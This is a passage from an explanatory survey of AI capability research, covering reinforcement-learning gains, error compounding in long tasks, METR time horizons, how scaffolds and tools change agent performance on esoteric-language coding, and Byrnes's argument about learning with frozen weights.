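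Much of the change was in how the model presented its answers. Du and colleagues found that the internal features training had strengthened most mainly tracked things like paragraph breaks and mathematical notation. Artificially strengthening these features in the base model reproduced about 80% of the gain from training. But over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a grader that ignored formatting, so some of the later gain came from better reasoning.

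All of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized models. A fair comparison requires both the base model and the trained one, and outsiders rarely have access to both for the leading commercial systems. Most of the training was also short compared with what a large developer can afford. The results are a good guide to a 7-billion-weight open model trained for a few hundred steps, but a much weaker guide to a frontier model.

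### New skills from old ones

Sun and colleagues found a clear case of reinforcement learning enabling a model to solve problems that it could not solve through repeated sampling. They wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that the solutions could not have been in any training data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved none in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training.

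Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards failed, as GRPO's formula suggests it would. Sun and colleagues instead began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. This left the share of complete solutions below 0.01%, but it brought the model close enough to succeed occasionally. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. An assessor who stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that the model could not learn the skill.

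Cai and colleagues got past the same obstacle by using worked solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the weaker model on solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Solutions from a stronger model can extend a model's abilities by themselves, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning extended them.

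Many apparently new skills are combinations of old ones. Suppose a task requires eight skills in a row, and the base model applies each correctly 30% of the time. It can perform every step, but it completes the whole chain only about once in 15,000 attempts, which is too rare for practical use. Even its pass@256 is below 2%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the chain about two times in three.

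*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports this pattern in an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, likewise found that models acquire new skills by composing existing ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The trained models could handle larger sets of numbers than those in training, as well as new expression structures, but they stayed weak on some lopsided structures.

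For a model to learn to combine skills, its training problems have to require combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models either on single operations, such as inserting one item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Models trained on single operations got better at those but improved little or not at all on sequences, while models trained on sequences improved at both. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight model trained on problems joined in pairs reached 69% accuracy on problems joined in threes, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems.

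The model also has to know the necessary methods before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols. One version worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one used either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the versions that knew one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The version that knew both learned which to use for each kind of problem and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

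Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to extend what a model can do in practice when the model already has the component skills, the training problems require combining them, and some attempts earn a reward. For someone judging a deployed model, the base model's pass@256 is not a safe upper limit on what further training could achieve.

### Facts that voting does not bring out

Inference-time methods may fail to get the right answer from a base model even when the model could already produce it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions directly, without chain of thought. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in this training, so the models could not have learned the answers from it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5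 and from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1. Majority voting over 32 answers from the base models barely helped, and chain of thought helped inconsistently.

The base models usually produced the right fact at least once in 256 samples. But a wrong answer was often more common, so voting would often pick it. A user with no outside source cannot tell which of several names is right. Reinforcement learning moved the right name to the top, which suggests that it improved the models' general ability to retrieve facts from their weights.

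Training corrected 84% of the errors on questions that the base model had answered correctly in at least 65 of 128 samples, and 52% on those with 9 to 16 correct samples. It also corrected between 6% and 13% of the errors on questions with no correct sample, though 128 failures do not prove that success was impossible. Training on only the training questions with no correct sample, which made up 18% of the data, gave 83% of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and the algorithm reinforced them.

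"The base model already knew it" thus describes the model's weights but is weak evidence of what a user can get from it. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate if answers are easy to check, but if they are hard to check, the same rate can amount to a lasting limit that only further training or an outside source removes.

### Errors over many steps

In a long task, one failure can spoil everything that follows. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that this dooms models that write one token after another. If each step is right with probability p, an answer of n steps is right with probability:

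P(all correct) = p^n

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, a task of n = 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. On this argument, long tasks stay out of reach however good the model becomes at single steps, because for any p below 1, pⁿ approaches zero as n grows.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same, and that nobody corrects mistakes. The last assumption matters most. A model that writes code can run it, see an error message and fix the line. If it fixes nine of every ten mistakes, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Many token choices also affect only the wording, so the number of steps where an error would matter may be far smaller than the number of tokens.

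Differences between tasks also affect the completion rate. A model with a 99% success rate per step on every task completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If the rate is instead 99.9% on half of the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, the average is still 99%, but the model completes 53%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete with probability s:

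n = ln s ÷ ln p

A model with p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has an even chance at 693 steps. The improvement of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete at those odds ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from knowledge and planning. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers, and at each turn the model had to look up the given words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept this up for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and the length of the context did not fully explain the decline. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more new mistakes. Because errors made further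 errors more likely, p^n, which assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p, overestimated these models' chance of completing n steps. Larger models still had this problem, but training models to reason before answering largely fixed it. GPT-5, with reasoning, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

He and colleagues point to a related cause. A model trained on single operations starts each one from a clean state during training, but in a long sequence it has to continue from the results of its own earlier steps, and these may be unlike anything in its training.

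### Voting on every step

Checking each step reduces the number of attempts needed far more than checking only the final result. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p = 0.9. About one complete attempt in 38,000 is free of errors. If a perfect checker examines each step and the model repeats any step that fails, it needs about 111 step attempts in total.

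Real checkers of unfinished work are imperfect, and their mistakes might accumulate too. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analysed a method that develops several partial solutions at once, scores them with a checker after every step, and replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. They proved that the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of steps T without the checker, but only polynomially with it, provided that the checker's error at each step is at most proportional to 1/T. Under this condition, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error allowed at each step.

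Voting can replace the scorer if each step has a definite answer that the model usually gets right. With p = 0.99 and independent attempts, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The table shows the chance of completing a whole task without an error.

| Votes per step | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 97% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.005% |
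| 7 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 99% |

A million-step task needs only a few more votes per step than a hundred-step task, because every two extra votes cut the error rate by a factor of roughly 30.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER on this principle and described it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

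Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy, but no history, so earlier mistakes could not encourage new ones. MAKER sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of the others, and threw out any that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. If one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of getting through n steps is:

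P(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−n)

The lead k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of n. A lead of three votes was enough for the million moves, because GPT-4.1 mini got well over 99% of single moves right.

MAKER refutes the claim that a system built on an unreliable language model must fail at very long tasks, but it does not show that such a system can do every long task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the puzzle divides into equal steps, and a short description of the position contains everything needed to choose the next move. Writing a legal brief has none of these features. Voting also makes errors more likely when the model is wrong more often than right, and it cannot correct a misreading that all the attempts share, as the experiment with factual questions showed.

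### How long a task models can complete

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It times people on a range of mainly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

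*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the test contained too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

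The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If the chance of a fatal error were the same in every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it closer to a fifth. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. The 99% horizon is likely to be much shorter still, and the rare failures that determine it are hard to measure with a test of this size.

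METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, so they are better defined than much office work. The results also depend on the scaffold. In software, a model can test its work as it goes, so a long time horizon there is weak evidence about its performance on equally long tasks where mistakes stay hidden until the end.

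## What tools and scaffolds add

A language model only produces text. When an AI coding assistant runs a program, the model writes a command in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs the command on a computer and adds the output to the context. The simplest agents repeat this loop until the model writes a final answer. Researchers call the loop ReAct because it alternates between reasoning and acting.

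The loop leaves the weights unchanged, so a tool helps only if the model can work out what to ask for, write the request correctly and interpret the reply.

### Four things a scaffold can supply

One thing tools add is exact calculation. The largest model that Laber and colleagues tested made a ruinous mistake about once in every 364 numbers when it added up a list. A Python interpreter can add 364,000 numbers without a mistake. But the model still has to notice that the task calls for a calculation and write the right program. If it confuses gross income with net income, the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong tax.

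A scaffold can also store information outside the context, such as a half-finished program or a table of results. The model has to save the right information in a usable form and reopen it when needed. Files that persist between sessions can serve as a kind of learning.

Feedback from the world gives the model information that is in neither its weights nor its prompt, such as what a new program does with a particular input. To benefit, the model has to choose inputs that would expose a mistake and then trace the failure to its cause. If it tests an addition program only on 2 + 2, it will miss any failure on negative numbers.

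Finally, a scaffold can divide the work by calling the model several times, for example as planner, worker and reviewer, each with its own short context. MAKER divided the Towers of Hanoi this way and voted on every move. The model has to be capable of each part, and someone has to split the task so that the parts fit together. The roles often all run on the same weights, so the reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the worker.

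### Programming in unfamiliar languages

A programming problem stays the same when the language changes. If a model solves a problem in Python but fails in another language, it knows the method and has trouble with the language. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used this to test five models on 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately strange:

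- Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255.
- Befunge-98 lays out its instructions on a grid, and the program can run through them in four directions.
- Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which the characters' lines change stored values.
- Unlambda builds everything out of functions and has no variables.

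In Brainfuck, the program `>[-<+>]<` adds one cell to its neighbour. It moves one cell to the right, then repeatedly subtracts 1 there and adds 1 on the left until the right-hand cell reaches zero. Adding two ordinary integers is much harder. Input arrives as character codes, so the digit 5 is read as 53, and a number above 255 doesn't fit in a cell. The program has to read each number digit by digit, carry, handle minus signs and turn the result back into characters.

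These languages appear in training data, but rarely. Sharma and Chopra found about 685,000 GitHub projects tagged "Python", 2,028 tagged "Brainfuck" and 11 tagged "Shakespeare". The test is therefore weaker evidence than talkie's about learning from nothing, but it resembles a common situation at work, where a company has its own configuration format that few outsiders have seen.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. No model solved anything in Whitespace, and every success in the esoteric languages came from the easiest quarter of the problems. Sharma and Chopra report that three solved examples in the prompt added 0.8 percentage points on average, but averaging the 25 combinations of model and language in their results gives a gain of about 0.25 points.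 Eight attempts per problem helped little, raising GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8%.

Examples can help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment from *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

GPT-5.4 achieved the top score, 11.2%, in Befunge-98, when it received feedback on its program's errors and could revise the program up to five times. Adding a second model call to comment on each failure doubled the number of calls without improving on this feedback.

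### The same problems with a workspace

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six coding agents. Each agent could edit files, run programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. Over three sessions, no agent's result in any language varied by more than two problems out of 80.

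The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison:

| | EsoLang-Bench | Follow-up with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Test runs | None, or up to five rounds of revision | Unlimited |
| Information about failures | Actual and expected output | Results of the agent's own tests, and the number of hidden tests passed |
| Final submissions | One, except in the revision and repeated-sampling runs | Up to three |
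| Tools | None | File editing, a command line and other programming languages |
| Work kept between problems | None | All files |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Temperature | 0.2 in the main runs | Each product's default |

The models differ too. Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini appear only in the follow-up. Kimi K2.5 nominally appears in both, but the follow-up's settings list the identifier for a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Only GPT-5.4 therefore allows a reasonably direct comparison.

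The follow-up was harder in one respect, because the agents had to invent their own test inputs. Sharma and colleagues also tried a stricter version that allowed three test runs and one submission per problem. Every agent's score fell, but the ranking stayed the same.

The same six models scored much closer together on SWE-bench Verified, a familiar test that uses real Python projects. Their scores there ranged from 73.0% to 79.6%, compared with a spread of 88 points in the esoteric languages.

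### Python programs that write Brainfuck

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, each at most 115 characters long. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and Opus's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

The Python code named the memory cells and kept track of the current position, so Opus no longer had to. It also contained functions for copying a cell or adding two numbers digit by digit, which Opus reused on later problems. When a test failed, Opus could correct the Python and generate the Brainfuck again. GPT-5.4 developed much the same method. Sharma and colleagues call it metaprogramming and had not suggested it in their instructions.

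The researchers banned the method to find out how much it mattered. Opus then solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also lost many points in Befunge-98. These drops probably exaggerate the method's effect, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the command line, which an agent can also use for other work, such as running a large batch of tests.

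When the agents had to write their generators in a specified language, Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. The method therefore needs a language the model knows well, which doesn't have to be Python.

GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results roughly show what each addition contributed. It solved 5 of the 80 problems with up to five revisions, 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent that could write generators. Unlimited testing and a workspace helped considerably on their own, but most of the gain came when it could also use generators.

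### Advice and working code

Weaker agents might not have thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based mainly on Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate digits, test unusual inputs and correct the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of helper code. The Brainfuck library could manage memory cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, but it contained no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

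| Agent | Language | Unaided | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped, so the agents did not fail because they lacked the idea. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck, so it could evidently use the library's code but had not managed to write such code itself. The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain because that library contained only a simulator for testing programs, and every agent could already run the benchmark's own interpreter without limit.

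Haiku's scores stayed near the minimum with both kinds of help. The weaker agents typically accepted the advice but carried it out badly. They wrote generators that produced incorrect code, skipped unusual inputs or patched the generated code by hand.

Extra test runs also helped only some agents. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs per problem from 3 to unlimited. Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku hardly improved at all. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, because the reusable code it wrote early on reduced the tokens it needed for later problems.

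### Lifting a limit or working around it

GPT-5.4 solved nearly every Brainfuck problem once it had a workspace, so someone who just needs working programs can treat the limit as lifted. The experiment without generators shows the main cause of this improvement.

GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of 80 problems when it wrote Brainfuck directly, so much of the limit remains. The agents worked around the difficulty by using a Python generator to keep track of the memory cells. The failure should therefore return in any product that can't run code. A generator would probably also be little help with tasks that start from existing Brainfuck, such as finding the mistake in someone else's program.

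Human programmers use the same workaround. Hardly any of them write machine code by hand, but we still consider them able to program computers. Building a small compiler for a strange language after reading a page about it is a demanding skill. Opus and GPT-5.4 must have had that skill in their weights, because the scaffold only gave them a place to use it.

By contrast, part of the skill behind Sonnet's success in Brainfuck came from the library. Tests for dangerous abilities could miss such gains. An assessor who tested Sonnet without the library would report a success rate of 15%, but the library, a few files of helper code that anyone could copy, raises it to 80%.

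### How much scaffolds matter elsewhere

Other studies differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. In February 2026, METR tested whether its plain scaffolds understated models' time horizons. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

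METR drew many random samples from the results to see how often each specialised product did better. Claude Code and the ReAct loop were about even, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests it did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed its time horizon.

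Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of scaffold had a small effect on success but a very large one on token use. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, whichever model it ran. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to idle until their time ran out.

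*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect on success. GAIA questions require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace tested five models on 139 questions in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, one gave the model separate roles as planner, actor and rater, and one made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

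The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that a software fault interrupted, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search function, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and had nearly equal estimated effects for Opus in Starace's statistical analysis, so the difference in tools may explain much of the gap.

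Extra structure can also lower accuracy. Haiku 4.5 answered 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it had to write a complete plan first, clearly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds. Having to plan in advance may handicap a model that plans badly.

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown et al., 2026) analysed public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. Once cost and benchmark were accounted for, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. On GAIA, however, changing the scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others', and any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order.

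### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. METR's ReAct loop already let the model run commands, read the results and try again, which left little for Claude Code to add. Gundlach and colleagues measured every scaffold against a single general-purpose one, in which the model does everything by writing Python. They point out that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools.

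Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, starting from a deliberately bare baseline that could not shorten a long context, retry a failed command or check the model's output. Adding these features and the ability to return to an earlier state raised three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points.

In the experiments with esoteric languages, replacing Claude Code or Codex with OpenCode, which offers similar tools, lowered the scores of Opus and GPT-5.4 by only one or two problems out of 80. Banning generators and removing the command line reduced their Brainfuck scores by 37 and 50 problems. An agent's ability to run code at all seems to matter much more than which competent product runs it.

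The result also depends on the task. A command line provides nearly everything an agent needs for METR's software tasks, while many GAIA questions require finding the right web page. Claude Code and Codex are also designed mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR ran its agents with no user present, and GPT-5 in Codex still often ended a run by offering the user further help.

Models differ in how much help they need and how well they can use it. In December 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models were especially sensitive. Starace expected the same pattern, but on the harder GAIA questions the strongest Claude model gained the most. Both patterns are plausible, because a weak model makes more mistakes that a scaffold could catch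 but may be unable to use the help, like Haiku with the Brainfuck library. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that different models do best with different designs. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers may train a model inside their own scaffold, which could explain this.

Whether the scaffold matters more than the model depends on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so it is unsurprising that the models differed by at most 5 points within any one scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study with a wider selection, in which twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points and five scaffolds with one model spanned 4.9. It also cites a test of 35 consecutive releases of a single scaffold, over which success did not improve significantly but the number of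 tokens nearly doubled.

### A fair comparison with fixed budgets

A team can use the following procedure to test whether a new scaffold is better than a plain one while avoiding the main problems in these studies.

1. **Decide what the result is for.** To predict how a product will perform, test the scaffold it will use. To compare models, run them all in one standard scaffold. To estimate the most a model can do, try several scaffolds, choose the best on one set of tasks and measure it on another.
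2. **Use at least two models and two scaffolds.** Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every combination on the same tasks. The plain scaffold should be a competent loop with the same tools as the new one, unless the tools are what the team wants to test.
3. **Tune both scaffolds equally.** Spend the same effort on each, and use tasks that are not in the final test. Otherwise the new scaffold may win only because its designers fitted it to the benchmark.
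4. **Set one budget per task.** Fix the money or tokens, the time, the number of test runs and the number of submissions. Count the tokens from every planner, reviewer and other helper.
5. **Let the cheaper scaffold use its savings.** If it costs a third as much and software tests can recognise a correct answer, it should get three attempts for every one by its rival.
6. **Repeat part of the test with a larger budget.** If only one scaffold improves, the original budget favoured the other.
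7. **Use the same machines and model provider.** A strict memory limit can stop a program that would otherwise have worked.
8. **Run every combination several times.** Compare the scaffolds task by task, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence.
9. **Read the failed runs.** METR found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Report the results both with and without runs that broke for technical reasons.

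Computing resources can affect an agent's score as much as many scaffolds do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use methods that needed more memory, which made the test easier. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

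The final report should give the success rate and the cost per solved task for every combination, and show whether the models gained equally. Two of the models in the test by Zhang and colleagues show why the last point matters:

| Model | Bare scaffold | Full scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |

GPT-5.4 scores higher with the bare scaffold and GLM-5.1 scores higher with the full one, so neither column alone shows which model is better. But with 100 tasks and two runs of each, leads of 2 or 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the full scaffold helped both models is much stronger than the evidence that it changed their order.

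If the new scaffold performs better, the team can remove its components one at a time to find out which made the difference. The team should leave everything else in place, including the command line.

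## Learning new concepts after training

Claude Opus became more efficient as it worked through the Befunge-98 problems because it kept the code it had written for earlier ones, though its weights did not change. Researchers disagree about whether a model with enough notes and saved code could master a field that did not exist when its training ended, or could only rearrange concepts it learned in training.

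### Byrnes's argument from frozen weights

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model with frozen weights cannot reproduce what a learning algorithm achieves by changing weights over millions of steps.

Byrnes starts from systems that learn over long periods. One is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Another is the human brain. Each has a rule for choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing its weights (or connections) so that later actions are better. Such a system can start with no skill, become an expert and discover strategies that nobody showed it. The argument then runs as follows:

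1. Someone trains a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q-network while the Q-network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.
2. The Q-network's later moves depend on how its weights have changed. To keep improving in the same way, the transformer has to work out the effect of every further change.
3. The transformer cannot use its own weights for this. It has only its activations, the temporary numbers that a forward pass computes.
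4. Each change builds on the one before, and there are millions of them, far more than the steps a forward pass can take one after another.
5. Training can therefore produce only the transformer that comes closest to the Q-network. It may play as well as the Q-network did in the training data, but it will not go on to play far better.

An ideal imitator such as Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would escape this conclusion by finding the Q-network's learning program and running it. But it needs unlimited computing power. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

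Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few steps of learning. It can also imitate someone who has just spent a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He doubts that it can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would extend to years of building a new field. He also warns against inferring that language models are stupid or could never scale to superintelligence.

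### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes illustrates the point with a model whose training data contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context and asks difficult questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

The difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix A, for example, is a nonzero vector v that satisfies:

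Av = λv

An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that is only rescaled, by some number λ, when multiplied by A. If A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. To follow even this small example, a reader has to know what a vector is and how to multiply it by a matrix. The textbook's later chapters use eigenvectors to explain other things.

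A model that learned linear algebra in training has all these concepts in its weights. The model in the thought experiment has to build them from the text, one on top of another, within a single forward pass. It has to start again for each new token because its weights haven't changed. A student might need weeks to learn the same material, but their brain changes along the way, so a sentence that made no sense at first becomes clear. Byrnes adds that if the student could send the finished notes back in time, their earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

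Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it, and the closest tests are indirect. Models fail most but not all CL-bench tasks, which supply unfamiliar rules. Talkie learned very little programming from examples in its prompt, but the prompt had room for only a few functions. Neither test had the models first spend a long time studying the material and writing notes on it.

### Notes, stored activations and rewards

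In the online discussion that followed, one participant objected that a model does not have to learn everything in one pass, because it can write down what it has worked out and read it in later passes. Written steps do remove the limit on serial computation, as the depth theorems show. A model could write that a matrix is a rule for transforming vectors, then use this sentence as a starting point for understanding eigenvectors.

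Byrnes replied that the textbook probably contains that sentence already. The model's notes only make the textbook longer, and the model still has to understand it from scratch on every pass. If understanding eigenvectors takes more serial steps than the model has layers, the model cannot come to understand them from any text.

This reply assumes that using a good explanation takes about as many steps as working it out, which is false for many intermediate results. In the problem of the five swapped objects, a model can continue from the last row it wrote without repeating the earlier swaps. A mathematician can likewise use a theorem without repeating its proof. Concepts may be harder to pass on, because someone can memorise the definition of an eigenvector and still not notice when one would be useful. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on how much of an understanding fits into text that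 a model can use in one pass, which the depth theorems do not establish.

The participant also argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. When a transformer processes a token, it stores some of the numbers that each layer computes and uses them when processing later tokens. Changing either the weights or these stored numbers affects what the next pass computes. If the model writes a good explanation of matrices, the numbers stored at the end of the explanation might represent the new concept well enough for later passes to use it.

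Both sides agreed that this has a limit. A layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so anything the top layers work out can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the activations behind it are thousands of numbers. The participant thought models might work around this limit by writing many tokens.

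Reinforcement learning could train a model to do this well by rewarding notes that later prove useful and teaching the model to look for another explanation when it doesn't understand one. The participant conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach the skill. Byrnes applies the argument to these models too, because their weights are also frozen after training.

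Another participant pointed out that the same reasoning could once have ruled out software tasks that take a person eight hours, since these involve some learning. Byrnes answered that such tasks require no real learning from a model that has read billions of lines of code. His answer makes the argument harder to test, because a defender can explain any success as a new combination of things the model already knew. A convincing test needs a field that is certainly missing from the training data, as linear algebra is in the thought experiment.

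### Transformers trained to imitate learners

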